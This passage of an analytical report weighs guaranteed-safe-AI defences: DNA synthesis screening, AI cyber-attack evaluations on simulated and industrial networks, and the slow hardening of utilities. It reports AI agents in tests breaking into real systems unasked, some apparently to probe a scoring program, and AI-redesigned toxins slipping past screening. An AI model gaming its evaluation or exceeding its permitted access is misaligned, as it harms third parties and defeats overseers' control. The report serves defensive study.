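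Much of the effort focuses on DNA synthesis. A researcher can send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back, and some laboratories make their own with a benchtop machine. Because DNA can encode parts of a dangerous virus, many companies check each order before filling it. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* sketches a much larger defence, a "civilisational immune system", built around this kind of check.

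### Ammann's chain

The defence has five steps:

1. Software predicts, for every DNA sequence that someone could make with benchtop methods, whether the resulting protein could bind to proteins on the surface of human cells and help a virus get inside. It tags the sequences that might.
2. Researchers build up a collection of antibodies, each able to neutralise one of the tagged proteins. (An antibody is a protein that attaches to a particular target and can block it.)
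3. Synthesis companies refuse to make any tagged sequence that no antibody can counter.
4. A database stores the antibody designs, and hospitals have the means to make the antibodies on site.
5. Laboratories sequence all the genetic material in environmental samples, such as sewage, and raise the alarm if a tagged sequence turns up.

Insulin, for example, binds to a protein on the surface of human cells, and the cells then take both inside, so a cautious version of step 1 would probably tag it. Step 2 would clear it, because researchers already have antibodies that neutralise insulin. Companies could keep selling the gene, and the database would gain an antibody that probably won't be needed.

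Ammann offers the chain as an illustration. She concedes that it is too hard for current capabilities and does not claim to have given enough detail to convince a sceptic. She argues that AI progress could make the chain feasible.

Step 1 must come with a guarantee, which she thinks is feasible because the model can be a sound overapproximation, like the model of the water tank. A virus can multiply only inside a cell. A modeller could therefore examine each pairing of a protein the virus encodes with a protein on the outer membrane of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, not much larger than many viruses. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. The modeller never needs to work out its effects on the rest of the body, such as how many times a particular patient will cough, which would take an impossible amount of computation to predict.

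A cautious model also rules out useful things. Ammann's example is gene therapy. Many gene therapies use the shell of a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, which is what step 1 checks for. Her later steps would still allow some of them, since a company could make a tagged shell if an antibody against it existed. But the antibodies that some patients already have can stop a gene therapy from working, and developers try to design shells that escape them, so the chain might block the best of those designs.

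### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses DNA synthesis as a leading example of what proofs cannot do. In a passage that Ammann quotes, he writes that we should not expect "provably-safe DNA synthesis machines". The machines on sale come with no guarantee that they cannot make smallpox. He argues that such a guarantee would be so valuable that someone would already have produced it if it were practical.

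His main argument is that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Ammann's pairwise check is a good reply to this. One commenter on Dickson's essay similarly complained that advocates had proposed something narrower than what Dickson was attacking, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Proving that would involve software and a list, and hardly any biology.

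Dickson's second argument, which the pairwise check does not address, is that a sequence can do harm in many ways. It might encode a new virus, for example, or someone might insert it directly into the DNA of a human cell. A proof about one route does not cover the others. Zac Hatfield-Dodds also discussed provably safe synthesis machines in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly which threats worry them and why.

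### What a cell-entry criterion leaves out

The criterion covers viruses that infect people. It does not cover bacteria that make people ill without entering their cells, or diseases of crops and livestock. It might catch some toxins, because a few also have to enter cells to do damage, but it was not written to find them. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* adds that synthetic DNA and RNA could, in theory, do harm without containing any sequence from a pathogen. A defender could write a further criterion for each of these threats, but each would need its own model and its own cautious bound, and nobody can show that the list of criteria is complete.

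Even for viruses, the model would have to include more than pairs of proteins. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, and some viruses need several of their own proteins to act together. Surface proteins also vary from person to person. Viruses mutate, so a guarantee about the sequence in an order would not automatically cover its descendants. A modeller could allow for all this by making the model even more cautious, but it would then flag more harmless sequences.

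### Predicting binding

Nobody has shown that software can carry out step 1 reliably enough for a guarantee. AI programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold often predict well how two proteins fit together if they bind, but they are less reliable at predicting whether the proteins bind and how tightly. The data are also incomplete. Gavi's *AI-designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports that the developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect humans for safety reasons, and that the model then performed poorly on proteins from those viruses. This makes the model less useful for step 1 as well as for an attacker.

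Researchers have had more success designing proteins that bind. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that some groups have produced specific binders for influenza and for the virus that causes COVID-19. This is encouraging for step 2 but weaker evidence for step 1. A designer can test thousands of candidates in a laboratory and keep one that works, but a guarantee requires that none of thousands of pairs works. A single wrong prediction can break that guarantee.

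A rough calculation shows how accurate the predictions would have to be. Human cells have roughly 3,000 kinds of surface protein. Suppose the software compares one ordered protein with all of them, and wrongly reports binding for one harmless pair in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, so the software would tag nearly every harmless protein. To tag only 1 per cent of them, it could make no more than about one such error in 300,000 pairs. It would also have to miss almost no threats, and lowering either error rate usually raises the other.

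### How many false alarms are too many

Under today's rules, a supplier investigates a suspicious order before deciding whether to fill it. Suppose a company receives 1,000 orders a day and a specialist needs an hour to investigate each alarm. If 1 per cent of orders raise a false alarm, one or two specialists can keep up. At 10 per cent the company needs about a dozen, and at 95 per cent it has to investigate nearly every order.

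Competition makes the tolerable false-alarm rate lower than this suggests. Jason Gammack, who heads a synthetic DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders, and can drive customers to suppliers that skip it. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order just to check that customers are legitimate, and names cost as a major barrier to wider screening. A voluntary system would probably fail at a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, but a compulsory one could survive a higher rate because competitors would bear the same cost.

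Ammann's chain handles an alarm differently, by requiring an antibody for the tagged sequence. At a false-alarm rate of 95 per cent, laboratories would have to find and test an antibody for almost every protein that biologists use. They would do this only once per protein, so the burden would shrink over time, but most biological work would have to wait until the collection of antibodies was large.

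*CRC-Screen* (2026), a preprint that attempts a mathematical guarantee for screening, found the same trade-off. Its method sets the alarm threshold statistically from known examples to limit the share of hazards that the screen misses. To imitate an unfamiliar threat, the researchers held back one family of organisms at a time and tested the screen on it. A screen based only on similarity to known hazards could meet the limit only by flagging every harmless sequence. A screen that combined similarity with the judgements of five language models and another measure of resemblance missed no hazards in any of ten tests and flagged only one harmless sequence across all ten.

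The guarantee is weaker than those results. It limits the expected miss rate to α + TV, where α is a target that the researchers set at 5 per cent. TV measures how far the hazards that arrive differ from the examples used to set the threshold, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If TV is 0.3, the limit is 35 per cent. If TV is 0.95, the limit is 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore weakest for deliberately novel threats, which Ammann most wants to exclude.

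### Antibodies and monitoring

The rest of the chain also has to work quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, new variants made several antibody treatments ineffective. An antibody stored for the original sequence might likewise fail against a mutated one, so hospitals would want several antibodies for each threat that bind to different parts of it.

Environmental sequencing finds a pathogen only after it has begun to spread. If cases double every three days and the first dose is given a week after the first detectable trace, cases will have grown about fivefold in that week. Making antibodies at hospitals would shorten the delay, which is presumably why Ammann includes it.

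The database would itself be dangerous, because a list of proteins that need countering is also a list of threats. Researchers who study screening already face a smaller version of this problem. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues withheld their supporting data, and other researchers have to request access from an international biosecurity organisation. Ammann's database would be far larger, and every hospital that made antibodies would need some of it.

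### How well screening works now

Current screening tools mostly compare an order with a database of "sequences of concern", those associated with known pathogens and toxins, and flag close matches. They do not predict whether a protein could help a virus enter a cell. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, these tools are meant to confirm that an order is safe, but in practice they can rule out only known threats and close variants. They also flag harmless sequences that come from regulated organisms.

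Screening tools do this limited job well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the same test sequences to several tool developers without telling them which were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97 per cent of all the sequences correctly. Many of the disagreements between tools arose because developers define a sequence of concern differently.

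AI-designed proteins were a harder test for DNA screening. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to write alternative versions of the toxin ricin. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), reports that they submitted the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies and virtually all the sequences passed screening. A White House biosecurity official suggested that the team not distribute its paper, and the researchers worked on a fix with the makers of screening tools before publishing.

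Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* in October 2025. *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, from WBHM, reports that they generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and that the screening tools missed thousands of them. After the repair, the tools caught 97 per cent of the variants judged most dangerous, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

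The near-total failure was for one toxin in the first trial, whereas the 97 per cent is for the most worrying part of a much larger and more varied set, so the two figures do not show an improvement from nearly zero to 97 per cent. No one knows how many of the missed variants would do harm, because the designs were computer predictions. In a separate laboratory study, researchers made redesigned versions of harmless proteins as stand-ins for harmful ones. According to a summary of that study by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough for a repaired screening tool to miss it while keeping the protein working.

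Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues then tested whether four repaired tools could recognise redesigned proteins from fragments of their DNA. They cut 5,505 redesigned sequences of concern into about 700,000 fragments and added about 170,000 fragments of harmless sequences. Two tools performed well without further changes. A third missed too many hazards and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but different versions of both did better. The test somewhat favoured the tools, because it mostly used redesigned sequences that at least three of the four had already recognised whole. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening tools. The team nevertheless warns that similarity-based screening will become less effective as AI design improves, and reports that no tool that predicts what a sequence does is ready for use.

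The repair worked, but it patched a weakness that researchers had found by testing. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI hope to escape this cycle of testing and patching, but there is no obvious way to do so in biology yet.

### Who has to screen in 2026

Screening has been voluntary for most of its history. Many large suppliers follow a common protocol written by an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Gammack calls this arrangement "largely an honor system".

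The United States went furthest towards making screening compulsory in 2026. Its 2024 rules were due to require suppliers, from 13 October, to look for sequences with dangerous functions, whether or not they resemble a listed threat. On 2 October, Ashwin Ram pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this. The White House replaced the 2024 rules on 5 November.

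*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, describes a policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with tools that NIST has tested, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

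It does not bind buyers who use only private money. Two bills before Congress would extend screening to the wider market. One, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. California is considering a similar state law.

The European Union has no common screening requirement yet. Its proposed Biotech Act, which the Council of the EU has published, describes national screening rules as divergent or absent. Health ministers first debated the act in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and New Zealand has its own initiative. Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could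 spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

One requirement in the American policy might allow something close to the narrower proof that Dickson's critic had in mind. A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will check this by testing, but engineers could also try to prove it, much as the HACMS builders proved that an aircraft discarded unauthenticated messages. They would need a stricter threat model, because HACMS assumed that attackers could not touch the aircraft, whereas the owner of a benchtop machine has physical access to it. Ammann adds that cryptography could let a customer show that a sequence had passed a check without revealing the sequence, which would help companies with trade secrets. Proofs like these would ensure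 that nobody skipped the screening, but whether the screening recognised a dangerous sequence would still depend on biology.

Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds this work, is unsure how long it will remain useful. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua Monrad, Janika Schmitt and Tessa Alexanian (2026) write that by 2030 Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. But they warn that AI agents may already have made many screening protocols inadequate without further repairs, and they are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it becomes less robust than they had hoped.

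### Protection that works against any airborne pathogen

Some defences work without recognising the threat. Ventilation and filters remove airborne particles whatever genetic sequence they carry, and a respirator (a close-fitting mask) filters the air one person breathes. Like the float in the water tank, these defences do not depend on correct data, so a filter can catch a new virus that is not in any database.

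The benefit of ventilation is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose an infected person sits in a room where the air is well mixed and only ventilation removes the virus. The concentration of virus then settles at a level inversely proportional to the ventilation rate, so going from one air change an hour to six cuts the concentration to a sixth.

A standard model puts the chance of infection at 1 − e^(−d), where d is the dose a person breathes in. If one air change an hour leaves each person with a 20 per cent chance of infection, d is about 0.22. Six air changes an hour reduce d to 0.037 and the chance of infection to just under 4 per cent. An N95 respirator has to stop at least 95 per cent of test particles. If it fits perfectly and the wearer never takes it off, it cuts the remaining dose by a factor of twenty and the chance of infection to about 0.2 per cent.

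Real protection would be lower, because respirators leak, people remove them to eat, and ventilation does less for someone standing face to face with an infected person. Neither measure comes with a proof, but they don't need one, because engineers can measure the model's errors using harmless particles, without handling a dangerous virus.

Clean air has gaps too, since it does little against diseases that spread through food, water, touch or insects, and nothing for crops. Good ventilation costs money in every building that has it, whereas one screening tool can check orders from thousands of laboratories. Screening may prevent an outbreak, while clean air slows one that has already begun, including a natural one.

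Many specialists divide the problem in roughly this way. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favoured several layers of defence, including safeguards on AI models and synthesis screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but "only one of many" tools (Wang Fang, 2026, *US Introduces New Rules to Regulate Synthetic DNA*, in Chinese). She wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made. A government that followed her advice could start preparing hospitals, improving ventilation and stockpiling respirators now, while researchers find out whether anyone can make Ammann's first step reliable.

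## Whether hardening can arrive in time

Verified systems can limit the damage from unrestricted AI only if utilities install them before attackers have AI that can exploit today's equipment. AI's ability to attack networks improves within months, but utilities often take a decade or more to replace equipment.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

The best public measurements of AI attacks come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, gives a model a goal such as taking over the network, and lets the model work without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's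 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32.

AISI's hardest range is Zero Energy, which, despite its name, simulates a company doing commercial research. The designers gave this network stronger security and did not plant a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the designers spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

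| Range | What it simulates | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | The same | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | The same | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
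| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | The same | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | The same | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models designed their own experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

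The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Most small water companies have no security team, however, and Haigh added that the simulated network might still be more secure than many real ones.

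AISI also estimates how quickly these abilities grow. It gives models hacking tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human expert would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

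Over the 15 months that ARIA gives its cybersecurity teams, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow about ninefold if it doubles every 4.7 months, and less than fourfold if it doubles every 8 months. AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks were too easy to show the model's limit.

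Attackers who want to use the best models must currently get round the developers' safeguards and monitoring. They will not face the same barrier with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI thinks open-weight models may reach comparable hacking ability in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. ARIA's programme ends late that year.

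### Tests on industrial equipment

An attacker who takes over a company's office network still has to find and operate the physical equipment. Cooling Tower, AISI's seven-step industrial range, was meant to test whether AI models can do this. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed it at first, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that they got stuck on the ordinary computers that came before the control system, so their failures were weak evidence about whether AI could attack the control system. The newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed the range.

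Booz Allen, an American consultancy, tested AI models in a laboratory with hundreds of real devices wired like a factory, including controllers, sensors and a robotic arm. The researchers gave the models the ranges of network addresses to attack but no engineering documents. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight objectives, although they had to wait for a person's approval before moving anything. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control equipment in just over 16 minutes.

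The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands. One model found a gateway that was already logged in to fourteen devices, and identified a way to send them real commands while showing the operators false readings. A verified firewall in front of those devices would have passed the commands because they came from an authorised machine. Some simple protections worked for a time. One controller refused a stop command at first, and a local setting once blocked a remote attempt to start a motor, but the models often found another route.

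The security company Frenos tested only planning, by giving ten models information about industrial targets and asking them to work out the steps of an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced successful plans in about 90 per cent of attempts. The best open-weight model did so in 36.2 per cent. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that some plans left out necessary steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos did not carry out the plans, so Booz Allen's test is better evidence of what AI can do to equipment. Both companies sell security services, so both have a commercial interest in alarming results.

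### AI agents in real systems

AI agents have also broken into real systems without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

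Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in response to the year's incidents that detecting them afterwards would not be enough.

None of these agents was trying to cut off power or water, but the incidents mean that a utility's threat model should include attackers that might damage a plant while pursuing an unrelated goal. A ransom payment or the threat of prosecution would not stop such an agent. A verified controller would be as effective against it as against a criminal, because the proof does not depend on the attacker's goal.

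People have also used AI to attack utilities. In January 2026, intruders in a Mexican water company's office network used Claude to explore the network. Claude found a device connected to the water controls whose login screen required only a password. HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*, a Japanese report on the security company Dragos, describes the case. There is no evidence that the intruders reached the controls.

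The most damaging recent attacks on utilities may not have involved AI. In the six months to October 2026, attackers caused flooding or loss of pressure at water companies in at least seven American states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. The NCSC nevertheless expects an AI-powered attack on British critical infrastructure within two years, The Straits Times reported in November (*Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*), because the agency believes AI lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale.

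### How quickly utilities can change their equipment

NIST's guide to securing operational technology gives a typical life of 10 to 15 years for control components, compared with 3 to 5 for office computers. Safety engineers also have to certify a new safety controller before a plant can rely on it. The main international standard, IEC 61508, sets no fixed period for certification, but a year is a reasonable guess for a new product. The standard also requires engineers to analyse the effects of every later change to the software.

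Suppose ARIA's programme produces a verified controller by the end of 2027, certification takes a year, and plants then replace a fifteenth of their controllers each year. No plant would have the new controller in November 2028, when the NCSC's two-year period ends. Plants would have replaced half of their controllers by mid-2036 and about two-thirds by early 2039, the end of the fifteen years that Dalrymple allowed in his 2024 thesis.

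AI can shorten only part of this process. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the objection that AI will help too late by pointing to AI's progress in formal mathematics, where success rates on the miniF2F benchmark rose from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. She also expects AI assistants to draft world models and specifications for experts to check. She may well be right, but the calculation above starts from a finished controller, so faster proofs would not shorten the fifteen years of replacement that follow.

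Devices that utilities can add to their old equipment, such as the verified firewall, largely avoid this delay. Dalrymple gave ARIA a similar reason for moving the programme towards software, saying that people can experiment and learn much faster in information technology. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If a crew could fit firewalls at one system a week, 1,000 crews could cover them all in a year, which is a large job but one a government could organise.

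ARIA could not pay for it, because its £59m, shared among those water systems, would come to about £1,200 each. The programme is paying for the tools and first components, and someone else would have to buy and install the products. The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* reports that the British government has announced £60m for the first phase of a National Cyber Shield, which would use AI agents to find weaknesses and respond to attacks, and £70m for a centre that deals with vulnerabilities. Each sum is about the size of ARIA's programme, so verification is already a substantial part of what Britain spends on new defences of this kind.

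Some American electricity companies can recover the cost of required security measures through customers' bills. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, credits this with raising standards across the industry. Small water companies have less money and face fewer rules. American law requires water companies serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cybersecurity, every five years. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to add cybersecurity to the states' regular inspections of water systems, but withdrew the requirement after several states sued.

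European law requires more. The NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services to manage their cyber risks and to give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires new digital products to be secure by default from December 2027, which should end shared factory passwords. It mostly exempts products already on the market, so a controller bought in 2020 can keep its old password. Britain's 2018 regulations require "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. None of these laws requires a mathematical proof, so a company that buys a verified product has to justify the extra cost on other grounds.

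### Finding bugs or proving their absence

General AI models can already find bugs for defenders to repair. Ammann objects that the same models are just as useful to attackers, who can exploit the bugs they find. She argues that verified software could take defenders out of the "cat-and-mouse game" altogether.

Defenders have some advantage if they get a new model before attackers do. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable bugs and the model can find 90 of them. If the developers use it first and repair all 90, an attacker who later runs the same model will find little. The developers need to find only the bugs that attackers' tools can find. But when a better model arrives that can find the other ten, the developers again have to use it before attackers do.

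AI companies tried to provide this head start in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). The scheme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners, and most of those named were large technology companies. Makers of industrial control systems complained that Anthropic had left them out (Nextgov/FCW, *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout*, 2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including infrastructure operators (Capacity, *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries*, 2026).

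The head start was short. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that by the end of April, GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Infrastructure operators that joined Glasswing in June therefore got access to Mythos more than a month after a rival company had a model nearly as good. In September, OpenAI started its own scheme, offering its models to water systems, electricity providers and local governments. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) adds that OpenAI is working with more than 35 technology and security services to put its models into their products. This may help small utilities more than direct access would, because they have few people who could use a model themselves.

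After a bug is found, the manufacturer has to write a patch, and the utility has to install it, often by stopping equipment that customers depend on. The mandatory standards for the North American transmission grid allow 35 days to assess a new patch, and another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk, but the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. Publishing a patch can increase the risk to a utility that is slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, and AI makes this easier.

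Whitehouse predicted in October 2025 that AI would reveal vulnerabilities faster than organisations could deal with them, according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*. He still expected defenders to end up "in a far better situation". That is plausible for a company that can update its software overnight, but less so for a plant that stops for maintenance once a year, because a repair that just misses one stop has to wait a year for the next.

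Slow patching is therefore one of the best reasons to verify industrial software. If a controller will run for fifteen years and its owner can rarely update it, the software needs to be correct when it is delivered. Zero Energy also supports verification, because it shows that test results can become outdated when a better model arrives. A company that tested its network with GPT-5.6 Sol could have concluded that AI could not break in, but GPT-6 Astra would have broken in on every completed run. The NCSC now advises treating cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A correct proof remains valid when models improve, as long as its assumptions still hold.

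Utilities cannot apply this to most of the equipment they already have, because old code is so difficult to verify. The NCSC advises taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. A water company that runs remote pumping stations with a small staff may be unable to do that, and a verified firewall could be the next best option.

Many attacks do not need a software bug. In the NCSC's annual report, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: a flaw in a system exposed to the internet, a deceptive email, the misuse of a genuine account, or an attack through remote-access services. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, which reports the figure, does not break it down by method. Deceptive emails and misused accounts can succeed even against perfect software. The figure covers large organisations of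 every kind, and small utilities are probably worse at basic security.

Hammer's newsletter *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, which collates American official records, argues that every confirmed attack on the country's water, pipeline and power facilities came through weak logins or remote access left open. In January 2024, for example, attackers guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for at least half an hour. A verified monitor whose specification included the tank's height could have closed the inlet, but so could a mechanical float. The EPA found that more than 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were breaking basic security rules.

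Ammann's contest between attackers and defenders would therefore continue even if all the software were perfect. Defenders would still be better off, because staff can change a stolen password the same day but may wait months to repair a flaw in a controller. Over the next two years, most utilities would gain more from more secure logins and fewer internet connections than from anything ARIA is likely to finish.

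### Risks that adoption would bring

If most utilities install the same verified firewall, one mistake in its specification or hardware could expose them all. Suppose instead that 100 utilities use different unverified firewalls, each with a 1 per cent chance of being breached in a given year. On average, one utility is breached each year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in a million.

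Now suppose all 100 use one verified firewall, with a 0.1 per cent chance each year that attackers find a flaw and use it to breach every utility at once. The average falls to one breached utility every ten years, so verification has made the typical utility ten times safer, but it has also made a nationwide failure much more likely. The nationwide failure matters more for the defensive argument, because the aim is to prevent catastrophe.

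The comparison understates the case for verification in one respect, because utilities already share unverified products. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Lee says that until about 2021, infrastructure differed so much between places that attackers had to design each physical attack for a particular site. Where utilities have since moved to common products, replacing a shared unverified component with a shared verified one reduces both the average damage and the chance of a disaster.

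Half the utilities could also use one firewall and half another, with separate teams designing and proving each. A flaw in one would then expose only half the utilities, though somebody would have to pay for the second proof. Putting both firewalls on every connection would give better protection, since an intruder would have to get through both, but a fault in either could cut the connection.

Updates are another shared weakness. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to network-management software from SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed the update. It carried the company's genuine digital signature, so checking signatures did not reveal the tampering. A verified product would face the same danger if its maker could replace the proven program with any other signed program.

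Proof-carrying code could reduce this danger. The maker sends a proof with each update, and a small checker inside the device confirms that the new program meets the safety specification before installing it. Someone who stole the signing key could still send an update, but the device would install it only if it met the specification. The maker would also need a way to correct mistakes in the specification, and an attacker could target that instead. Requiring an engineer to visit each site before its specification can change would make an attack on thousands of sites very slow, but it would slow an urgent correction just as much.

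Automation can also leave a company without people who can run its plant by hand. Staff in Ukraine restored power that way in 2015. Hammer notes that remote connections let two people run a plant that once needed six, so the other four may not be there in an emergency. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators lose skills they rarely use, yet have to take over from the automatic system when something has gone badly wrong.

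A more reliable controller makes this worse, because it gives staff less practice. If a plant needs manual operation once in ten years, and a tenth of the staff leave each year, about two-thirds of those on duty the next time will never have done it there. Regular drills are the obvious remedy, and American pipeline rules already require operators to rehearse manual operation.

Drills are not enough if the controller runs the plant in a way that people cannot copy. A grid controller that responds in milliseconds might safely keep less power in reserve than human operators would need. If it then failed, even well-trained staff could not react fast enough to take over. This is another reason to require operators to keep more reserve than the controller needs.

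## Whether protecting a few domains lowers the total danger

Suppose engineers overcome every difficulty described so far, and verified controllers and firewalls protect a country's power, water and ports. An attacker, whether a person or an AI system, can still do harm somewhere else.

Nora Ammann thinks the protection would be worth having anyway. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she argues that rogue people or AI systems would find it harder to cause "large-scale havoc", and that this may be essential to "preserving our collective ability to navigate" the arrival of more advanced AI.

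Her critics disagree with her for different reasons. Zac Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates speak of "well-understood closed domains" only when they discuss feasibility. He did not argue that an AI would bypass those domains. Andrew Dickson argues that if nobody can prove that a drone will never hurt anyone, a proof against losing control of AI is even less likely. A commenter on Ammann's post asked "what fraction of economically valuable work" the approach could cover if it worked only where people can formally verify the answers.

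The most important objection here is that an AI outside human control could do damage, or gain strength, without touching the protected infrastructure. How serious this is depends on whether the attacker can succeed by hitting any one of many targets or has to complete every step of a plan.

### When any one target will do

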